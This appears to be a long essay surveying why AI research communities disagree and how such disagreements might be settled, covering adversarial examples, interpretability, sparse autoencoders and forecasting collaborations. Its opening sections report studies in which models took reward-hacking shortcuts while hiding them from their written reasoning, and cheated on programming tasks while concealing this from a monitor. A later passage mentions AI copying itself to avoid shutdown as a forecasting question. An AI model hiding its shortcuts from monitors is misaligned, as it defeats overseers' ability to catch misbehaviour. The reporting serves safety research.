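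Stronger models will also need written steps for fewer tasks, because they can do more within a single pass, and a different design could reduce the need further. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. Tests like METR's therefore need to be repeated for each new kind of model.

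### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it can do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

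According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and was not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

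If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by the language in its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

This supports Barez and colleagues' warning against taking a model's written reasoning at face value. They attribute unfaithful reasoning partly to a mismatch between the model's parallel computation and its sequential text. But that mismatch stayed the same throughout the run while the share of unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled, which counts against it as the main explanation.

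The early part of the run is encouraging for the safety position, because the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts and a monitor would have had plenty to find. But by the end it had learned to take many shortcuts of the same kind without mentioning them, which is discouraging because it evidently never needed to mention them. Korbak and colleagues had warned that this could happen if developers trained the reasoning directly, and Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, or whether a penalty could also hide reasoning that a task requires.

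Developers might be able to train in the opposite direction. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. They sample several chains for the same prompt and calculate

log *P*(output | its own chain) − log [average of *P*(output | chain) over all the sampled chains],

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains, and the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, and the difference is about 0.98 before the division. If the output were equally likely after all four, the difference would be zero, so vague reasoning that could precede any output earns nothing. A second term discourages the model from giving its words new private meanings.

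Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it from a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify which solutions were really cheating. The new training raised the share of these that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, but rewarding the model simply for writing more raised the share caught to just 3.9%. Across their experiments, monitorability and faithfulness improved together, so a method designed to improve the property that safety researchers study also improved the one that NLP researchers study.

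## Why the communities reached different conclusions

Researchers who study models' written reasoning mostly accept one another's experiments. They disagree about how far to trust the text because some want an explanation of the model's answer and others want a warning of misbehaviour. Other disagreements can arise because two groups use the same word for different things, measure with different instruments, or don't read each other's work.

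One can test these four explanations by imagining a particular disagreement with one factor removed and asking whether the two sides would still disagree. To remove differences in wording, one replaces the contested term with each side's own definition. This test is better at identifying what sustains a disagreement than what started it. Two groups that drifted apart ten years ago may have since developed different methods, and those methods could keep them in disagreement even if they began reading each other's work.

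### Different words

People rarely ask for the definition of a word they already use, so two communities can use the same term for different things for years without noticing. For example, researchers measured two different abilities and called both "in-context learning".

Shared names are becoming more common in AI research. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) examined 564,861 AI-related papers submitted from 2020 to October 2026 and sorted those whose titles begin with a name and a colon, such as "PRISM: …", into 200 topics. Two papers on different topics were 4.33 times as likely to share a name in 2026 as in 2020–2022. Two papers on the same topic were only 1.12 times as likely to, which may not be a real increase. The name PRISM appears on 148 papers in 92 of the topics, including a method for outlining cells, a model of physical space and a framework for AI safety.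 Popular names like this account for much of the increase, but name sharing still rose 1.91-fold even without the 20 most common names and six labels for types of publication.

Most of these collisions are harmless, because readers are unlikely to confuse a method for outlining cells with a safety framework. Papers that share a name are harder to tell apart when they are on the same topic. For example, two papers called AutoInit both propose ways to set a network's starting weights. When exactly two papers shared a name, a standard search program given that name and three words from the right paper's abstract picked the right paper 80.0% of the time if the other was on a different topic, but 66.9% if both were on the same one. The word "feature" causes similar trouble because robustness and interpretability researchers apply it to the same networks, and the context doesn't reveal which meaning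 they intend. But Ning and colleagues counted method names, not concepts, so their study doesn't show that misunderstandings of words like "feature" have become more common.

Different fields can also use the same method under different names, which makes the overlap hard to see. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, gives the example of a calculation that scores each item in a network based on the scores of the items linked to it. Network scientists call it eigenvector centrality, web engineers call it PageRank, and people who rank academic journals call it Eigenfactor. He had a language model describe the computation in each of 109 papers without naming the paper's field or method, then searched for papers from different fields that used the same method. Average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one, was 0.222 when he searched the papers'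 abstracts and 0.513 when he searched the new descriptions. Four programs that other researchers had trained to find related papers did worse than simple word matching on the abstracts.

Kulikowski chose methods that he knew appeared in several fields, so these scores don't show how common such hidden matches are. Interpretability seems to have them. According to *Mechanist* (2026), interpretability researchers often use different terms for closely related mechanisms, and their work is spread over preprints, conferences and blogs. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on extracting findings from tables of data. It argues that researchers group their work by task name rather than by problem, and that people who build similar systems often don't know of one another.

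Agreeing on definitions would resolve most of the argument about whether non-robust features are "real" and much of the one about whether a jump in scores counts as "emergence". It wouldn't settle whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, because that is a question of fact.

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) analysed survey answers from 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at ACL conferences, about 5% of all such researchers. They asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, deliberately leaving "understand" undefined. The respondents split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing.

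Respondents' answers were correlated with their other opinions, which would be unlikely if they disagreed only about the meaning of "understand". Those who agreed were less likely to think that the field focuses too much on scaling up models (a correlation of −0.35) and more likely to think that recent progress leads towards artificial general intelligence (0.42). The second correlation is weaker evidence, because the survey didn't define "artificial general intelligence" either. The first suggests that researchers would still disagree about what to work on even if they shared a definition of "understand".

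### Different instruments

Two groups can define their terms the same way and still get different results because they used different metrics, attack sizes, models or numbers of training runs. The share of adversarial examples that looked like bugs depended on the size of the attack, and how suddenly some abilities appeared depended on how many training runs researchers did. In each case, two groups could report their results accurately and still publish papers with contradictory titles.

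This explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can use each other's measurement methods. Yin and Steinhardt did this for in-context learning and found that the choice of measure explained most of the disagreement, though few disagreements are resolved this clearly.

The groups led by Geirhos and Burgert would probably still disagree about texture if they used each other's tests. Even if both groups ran both tests on the same network and got the same results, they would have to decide which test measures what they mean by "relying on texture", and they could not settle that with more measurements.

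Researchers' choice of instrument may also depend on which community trained them. Someone who knew the NLP work on probes, for example, might have asked sooner to see sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines.

### Different purposes

Researchers can accept all of each other's results and still disagree because they have different goals. Blöcker, Rosvall and colleagues describe such a split, outside the five cases, in *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science* (2026). Network science and deep graph learning both study networks, such as friendships or links between web pages, and a 1982 paper by John Hopfield influenced both fields. Network scientists build models with explicit assumptions because they want to know how networks are organised. Deep graph learning researchers train neural networks, mainly to make accurate predictions.

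These aims lead to different standards of evidence. Suppose a neural network predicts friendships with 90% accuracy. Someone who only wants good predictions might stop there. A network scientist would want to compare the result with a null model, for example by shuffling the friendships at random while keeping each person's number of friends the same. If a neural network trained on the shuffled data still reached 85%, most of the original accuracy probably came from how many friends each person has. Blöcker and colleagues complain that deep graph learning researchers seldom use such comparisons. They also cite a finding that some neural networks designed for changing graphs perform about as well without information about time. This would concern anyone who wants to know what the networks have learned about change, though perhaps not someone who only needs predictions.

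Several disagreements between AI communities follow the same pattern, including those over invisible changes to images and what makes a feature spurious. In interpretability, the two communities kept arguing even after finding each other's work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that when NLP researchers accused the mechanistic community of overlooking established methods, its defenders replied that its detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight.

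A difference in purpose explains a disagreement better when people stated their purposes before they saw the results, because a researcher whose method fails a test can always make the excuse that it was meant for something else. There are good reasons to judge sparse autoencoders by how well they find unknown concepts, but the Google DeepMind team had expected them to pass its test, which used a known concept.

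### Social separation

Separation could have caused the other three factors. Researchers who share no reviewers, students or funders have nobody to tell them that a word has another meaning, that a measurement needs a baseline, or that their problem matters to someone else for a different reason. By the time the groups meet, each has its own vocabulary, methods and aims.

AI safety has many of the institutions that would let a community develop this way. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community. A student could discover the subject through a campus group, read about it on a forum and take a job in it without joining an older academic field. Grants also helped, including some from the FTX Future Fund in 2022. Transformer's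 *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. But the separation is far from complete. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that peer-reviewed safety research includes a good deal of work on adversarial training and robust classifiers, which the robustness community also studies.

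Career incentives can keep research communities apart even when they would benefit from contact. Blöcker and colleagues point out that network scientists publish mostly in physics and interdisciplinary journals, while deep learning researchers publish at a few large conferences. Tenure depends on the prestige of those venues, so junior researchers take a risk by publishing in the other field's venues. Each field therefore misses useful results from the other. Some graph-learning researchers got better predictions when they borrowed network scientists' methods for tracking the order of events. Blöcker and colleagues argue for this explanation but don't measure the effect, and their argument is mostly about knowledge that each field lacks, which need not lead the two fields to contradictory conclusions.

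Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and their 3.1 million citations. The share of citations going to computer science, including NLP itself, rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. The share going to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. By this second measure, NLP had only become about as inward-looking by 2022 as the average of the 23 fields they compared, though Wahle and colleagues find the trend alarming.

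These numbers are good evidence that NLP has moved away from linguistics, which now receives a much smaller share of NLP's citations outside computer science than it did in 2000. Machine learning received about as many of NLP's citations as all the fields outside computer science combined, so the numbers are poor evidence that NLP researchers ignore it. The study took all its NLP papers from the ACL's archive, so it can't show how often safety researchers' forum posts cited NLP.

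Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, compared three groups more directly, using 32,559 papers from NLP conferences, vision conferences and NeurIPS, which stood for machine learning. They calculated

number of citations from one group to another ÷ number expected if researchers chose papers from the collection at random.

For 2022–2024, this ratio was about 2 for citations within each group. It was 0.06 from NLP to vision and 0.11 from vision to NLP, so those two groups hardly cited each other. But it was 1.12 from vision to machine learning, slightly more than random choice would produce.

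The comparison doesn't adjust for topic. Someone who writes about reconstructing 3D scenes has little reason to cite a paper on translation, so a low ratio may reflect a sensible division of labour. Showing neglect would require counting citations between papers on the same problem, such as shortcuts in image classifiers and in language models.

Co-authorship is a stricter measure of contact than citation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied AI safety and AI ethics, a different pair of communities from those in the five cases. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers stayed within one community. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships linked 16.9% of the possible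 pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels.

Other figures in the same study make the gap look smaller. Just over half of these authors (51%) counted as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two communities. But this figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general, with a few people writing papers with many others.

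The disagreement may also have caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments contributed to the split. One is that work on speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. The other is that ethics researchers' calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on. People who accept either argument have a reason not to work with the other community, and a joint conference wouldn't remove it.

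### Applying the test to the cases

For each disagreement, the table gives the factor that seems to matter most and what researchers would probably still disagree about without it. Most of the disagreements involve more than one factor, so the choice of main factor is sometimes close.

| Disagreement | Main factor | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Do attacks exploit bugs or real patterns? | Instruments: attacks differed in method and size | The role of superposition |
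| Are non-robust features "real"? | Words: one group required usefulness beyond predicting labels | Very little |
| Do invisible changes matter for security? | Purposes: stopping attackers or understanding networks | Whether resisting small changes helps against large ones |
| What makes a feature spurious? | Purposes: researchers want to prevent different failures | Whether a given feature works in a given setting |
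| Do networks lack the right feature or underuse it? | Instruments: one group tested outputs, the other also activations | How often each happens with ordinary data |
| Do image networks prefer texture? | Instruments: one test set cues against each other, the other removed them | What counts as texture |
| Do abilities emerge suddenly? | Instruments: metrics and numbers of runs differed | Thresholds in the loss, and the meaning of "emergence" |
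| Which heads produce in-context learning? | Words: one name covered two abilities | Whether the selection of heads was fair |
| Did safety researchers rename old ideas? | Separation: the newcomers hardly read NLP papers | How much the newcomers added |
| Are sparse autoencoders useful? | Purposes: finding unknown concepts or detecting known ones | How often the concept is unknown |
| Can one trust written reasoning? | Purposes: explaining an answer or catching misbehaviour | Whether future models will need written steps |

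Separation between communities is the main factor in only one of these disagreements. Two of the others, about non-robust features and about texture, arose among researchers who shared venues and cited one another. Ilyas and colleagues answered Nakkiran in a published reply, and Burgert and colleagues gave their paper the same main title as the one they disputed, with the word "not" added. These researchers knew each other's work in detail and still reached different conclusions, so separation isn't necessary for a disagreement. The citation data are consistent with this, since both arguments were about image classifiers, and vision researchers cite machine learning research freely.

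Separation isn't enough to make fields reach different conclusions either. The fields in Kulikowski's examples arrived at the same calculation without reading each other's work. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) reports that six to twelve fields, depending on how strictly one defines independence, separately developed mathematics for recognising when a system is at a critical point. The clearest cases include neuroscience, traffic research and machine learning. But both studies looked for agreement, so they can't show how often separated fields agree.

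A cause can still matter when it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. To show that separation matters in this way, researchers would have to compare how often separated and connected groups disagree about similar questions, or how long their disagreements last. The table can't provide this comparison because it includes only questions on which people disagreed.

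The NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities have had much more contact since 2023, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Reading each other's papers can fix missing citations and repeated work, the main complaints at the time. But the increased contact did not produce agreement about sparse autoencoders, which divided even the mechanistic community. The communities' separation therefore seems to explain their duplicated work better than their conflicting conclusions.

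### Misjudging one's own community

So far "community" has meant a group with a position, but the NLP survey shows that researchers can be wrong about what others in their field think. Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with each statement and how many others they thought would.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
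| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as linguistics and cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

Respondents greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in scaling. They all worked in the same field and 96% had attended an ACL event in the past three years, so lack of contact can't explain the error. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling may not have reflected what most researchers thought. If NLP researchers can misjudge their own field by 30 percentage points, an AI safety researcher who relies on conference talks and social media is unlikely to judge it better. Some apparent disagreements between communities may therefore be between only their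 most vocal members.

The survey's sample was small and skewed. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, and more people heard about the survey through Twitter than in any other way. The survey took place in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and opinions about scale have probably changed a great deal since. These limitations do less to explain the gap between respondents' own answers and their predictions of others' answers, because they were predicting the answers of a group much like themselves.

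The survey also found that some NLP researchers had concerns that people often associate with AI safety. Among respondents who took a side, 58% thought artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Julian Michael and Samuel Bowman, who helped run the survey, both later supported the main statement of the safety position on monitoring written reasoning.

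The 82% support for more interdisciplinary work is difficult to reconcile with Wahle and colleagues' finding that NLP's citations increasingly go to computer science. Michael and colleagues suspect that many researchers like the idea but don't know how to get useful results from it. The career incentives that Blöcker and colleagues describe could also keep researchers from reading as widely as they want to.

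### What citation and co-authorship counts leave out

A citation can express agreement, criticism or politeness, and a simple count doesn't distinguish between them. Muntakim and colleagues tried to separate them by searching papers for sentences that dispute earlier claims. Only 1.5% of the links in their collection were labeled "dispute", and three people who checked a small sample of those labels accepted just 63%. Phrases such as "unlike prior work" usually introduced a difference in method rather than a disagreement.

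A missing citation doesn't prove that a paper's writers hadn't read the work. The developers of causal scrubbing, for example, knew the earlier research they forgot to cite. A lack of collaboration is just as ambiguous. Two people may never write a paper together because they disagree, because they agree and have nothing to argue about, or because they have never met.

Conference records also miss much of the relevant contact between the communities. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and neither their study nor Wahle and colleagues' covered AI safety researchers' forums. A week-long forum argument between NLP and safety researchers would therefore not count as contact, even though a single citation in a list of twenty would.

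## Ways of settling the disagreements

Researchers disagree about whether parallel work under different names is a problem. The safety researcher who wrote a 2023 forum post accusing colleagues of renaming old ideas had often heard people advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature. The critic feared that separate vocabularies were isolating a generation of researchers from useful work. For example, safety researchers tried in 2022 to make a network easier to interpret by having neurons in the same layer compete, and hardly discussed earlier uses of the idea. The image network AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012.

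Several commenters disagreed. One thought that two groups with different names for a problem bring different perspectives to it, which often helps. Another argued that people don't see every implication of what they already know, so describing an old idea in new terms can reveal something they missed. Merging two ideas can also hide a difference between them. For example, the critic considered detecting a deceptive model almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular cue. A commenter replied that deception is harder to define and needn't make a model behave very differently.

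Separate groups are most valuable when they make different mistakes. If two groups each get 20% of their conclusions wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same question only 4% of the time. If they share a flawed method, both could be wrong as often as 20% of the time. Having separate groups only helps if someone compares their conclusions, so this benefit is a poor reason for groups to ignore each other's published work.

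Cases where newcomers made mistakes that an older literature had warned about would support the critic, and the early lack of random baselines for sparse autoencoders may be one. Rediscoveries that added something the older group had missed, such as the theory of when superposition benefits a network, would support the commenters. Each side can find examples, so a fair test would need a sample of rediscoveries that neither side chose, with an estimate of how much earlier work each one repeated and how much it added.

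### A published exchange

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on a paper by Ilyas and colleagues that attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features, along with replies to each. The editors, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, wanted to give researchers a reason to put effort into discussing other people's work, as they explain in the introduction to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). They invited comments from people already studying the results and from experts on the subject. Everyone could respond before the final version appeared.

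The exchange produced new experiments. Replication is especially important in this field because researchers have to play both attacker and defender, and can easily use a weak attack by accident. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each replicated the relabelling experiment, in which a network learns about real classes from altered images with wrong labels. No commenter reported a failed replication, and some changed their minds more than once as they ran experiments.

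Goh also tested a rival explanation, that the attacks had added faint traces of ordinary, visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), he estimated that visible features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy when target labels were chosen at random. He found no evidence that they affected the version in which a fixed rule chose the labels, so the main argument still held. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show why the fixed rule guards against such traces. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the attack raises the feature's correlation with the new labels from 0 to 0.1, which a new network could learn from. If the rule swaps the two labels, the correlation rises only from −1 to −0.9.

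Another comment led to agreement about wording. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to recognise real classes by training on another network's ordinary mistakes, and suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that this was close to what they had meant. If a fairly accurate network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

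The discussion also narrowed the original claim, though Ilyas and his co-authors kept their main thesis. They accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs and said they had not meant that the data alone cause adversarial examples. They promised to make both points explicit in the paper.

Nakkiran called the formal definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous" because every dataset has such features under it. For any robust feature, one can invent a function that matches it on every real photograph but gives a different value on slightly altered ones. The function counts as useful and fragile under the definition, but it reveals nothing about the photographs. The reply to Nakkiran doesn't address this objection, although the reply to Goh calls a more precise definition an important direction for research.

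The exchange clarified each side's claims and confirmed the main experiment within three months of the paper's release. It could not settle how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs, because nobody had a way to measure that yet. Crawford and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds only years later. The format also depends on people being willing to take part, and some commenters spent weeks on their experiments.

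### A more abstract description

Two accounts of the same network can both be right if they describe it at different levels of detail. Researchers have argued that this is true of networks trained to do modular addition, which is addition in which the numbers wrap around at some *n*. On a clock face *n* is 12, so 9 + 11 gives 8. The task is so simple that researchers have been able to work out in detail how networks do it, but they have reported different algorithms.

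In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described what others later named the "clock" algorithm. The network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150. These add up to 240 degrees, the position of 8.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks instead use a "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint between 3 and 5 lies towards 4 o'clock, as does the midpoint between 2 and 6. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies towards 10 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 8 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 4 and 10, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the network also has to arrange the numbers around the circle in other ways. Zhong and colleagues found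 both algorithms in a single network.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it is also divisible by 4, it must be 8.

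This works exactly only when *n* has suitable factors, and a prime number such as 59 has none. McCracken and colleagues claim that networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron responds in a wave as the numbers go round the circle, with some frequency *f*. For *n* = 59 and *f* = 20, numbers that are three apart get similar responses, so one neuron might respond to 5, 8, 11 and 14 together. The network then adds up the evidence from several frequencies. In a simplified model, its score for a possible answer *k* is

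the sum over all frequencies *f* of cos(2π*f*(*k* − *a* − *b*)/*n*),

where *a* and *b* are the two inputs. Every cosine equals 1 for the correct answer, while for other answers they partly cancel. With *n* = 59, the scores of three candidates change as follows:

| Frequencies used | Correct answer | One too high | Three too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 20 | 2.00 | 0.46 | 1.94 |
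| 1, 20 and 8 | 3.00 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear separation grows only with the logarithm of *n*. They then trained networks of several designs, with one to four layers, on many values of *n*. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in networks that used the clock or the pizza, and replacing neurons with fitted waves generally didn't reduce accuracy. For *n* = 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly. The unifying account predicts things that neither the clock nor the pizza predicts by itself.

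The account also reconciles results from different test systems. Some researchers had found about *n*/2 frequencies in their networks, while others had found only three to seven. McCracken and colleagues could move a simple network from the larger number towards the smaller by adding a layer or letting it learn its own representation of the inputs. They don't know why this happens.

McCracken and colleagues think their approximate groups fit both modular addition and a related task, combining permutations (ways of reordering a list), but they haven't tested the many similar tasks in between. There is reason for caution, because an earlier theory was also supposed to cover both tasks until Stander and colleagues found that networks handled permutations differently. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract account to a search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different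 data structures. The account leaves out that kind of detail, which isn't needed to describe what networks have in common but would be needed to repair a particular one.

### A shared benchmark

Groups that report different results because they tested their methods differently can agree to use the same test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides one for methods that locate things inside language models. Its team comes from both communities that interpret such models and includes Yonatan Belinkov, who complained in 2023 that newcomers ignored earlier NLP work.

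Part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". A method picks out the components it considers responsible. The benchmark then replaces the activations of everything else with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, and measures how strongly the model still prefers "Mary". The faithfulness of the circuit is

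(preference with only the circuit intact − preference with nothing intact) ÷ (preference of the whole model − preference with nothing intact).

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model give the right answer, while others wanted every component that affects the answer, including harmful ones. Suppose the preference is −2 with nothing intact and 2 for the whole model. A circuit with only the helpful components might reach 4, for a faithfulness of (4 + 2) ÷ (2 + 2) = 1.5. A circuit that also includes the harmful components might reach 2, for a faithfulness of 1. Someone who wants good performance would prefer the first circuit, while someone who wants to explain the model's actual behaviour would prefer the second.

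The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes, but one rewards high values and the other rewards values close to 1. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) invited other researchers to compete on the benchmark and reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that there was no clear winner. One team's method did especially well on one score, and another team's did especially well on the other. Researchers could use the common test to rank methods for each goal, but not to decide which goal to pursue.

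The other part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method has found the right place, replacing the activation there with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. In one test, they gave Gemma-2-2B easy science questions and changed the activations that each method had identified as representing its answer. Averaged across layers, this had the predicted effect in 70% of cases for autoencoder features, 82% for selected neurons and 88% for directions trained for the purpose.

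This result agrees with AxBench and comes from a different kind of test. But here too the researchers specify the concept in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well autoencoders find unknown concepts, which is what some people value them for. As Mueller and colleagues put it, "A benchmark is a claim as to what should be considered important." People who disagree about what is important therefore have a reason to reject the test.

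A high score can also be misleading. The one team that entered this part of the competition used more flexible, non-linear methods, which raised Llama 3.1's score from 75% to 83% or 84% on a task about which continent a city is in. But Arad and colleagues warn that such methods can be flexible enough to find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't use. NLP researchers had the same problem with probes, and the benchmark needs further controls to rule it out. It also needs more participants, since only four teams entered the competition.

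### Opponents who design a test together

Benchmarks usually come from people with their own view of what matters. In an adversarial collaboration, by contrast, researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral moderator, and commit to the test before seeing the results. Psychologists including Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers have promoted the idea for more than twenty years.

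*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, partly because they had to agree on how to measure things, but thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their theories. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Another discovered that one of the team's own data analysis decisions had caused part of the conflict. These impressions are probably too favourable, because everyone who responded had finished or nearly finished a project.

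*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes a difficult test of the method in AI safety. The project involved 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Both groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31.

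| | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters hardly changed each other's views in four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments.

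Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Definitions explain some of it. The groups were much closer on severe harm over the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or well-being, than on existential catastrophe this century. But most of the original disagreement remained when both groups answered the same question.

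The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes should, on average, narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. Other questions often wouldn't help much either, because the groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power.

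The institute suggests that the groups began from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. A reader of the summary suggested that this trust in theory could be a result of the concerned participants' position instead of a cause of it, because anyone who predicts a break with history has no precedent to cite and has to rely on theory.

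In a 2026 psychology project, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The question was whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where those people live. Language models listed the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined. In two experiments, the team varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the community the participants came from. Participants overestimated more when the minority in the picture was also a minority in their community, and the confidence of the two camps converged.

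The project had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the language models helped. They probably contributed less to its success than the choice of a question that an experiment could answer directly. Many disagreements about neural networks are closer to that question than to the forecasts for 2100. For example, the groups that disagree about whether image networks prefer texture could agree on a definition of that preference and a set of altered pictures before testing any network. They might still disagree about the best definition, but neither could change the definition after seeing the results.

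### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, propose asking whether an explanation is useful as well as whether it is true. They apply this to three well-known puzzles:

- **Double descent:** as a network gets larger, its errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again.
- **Grokking:** a network gets every training example right but does badly on new ones, then suddenly improves after much more training.
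- **Lottery tickets:** a large untrained network contains a small part that could learn the task just as well by itself.

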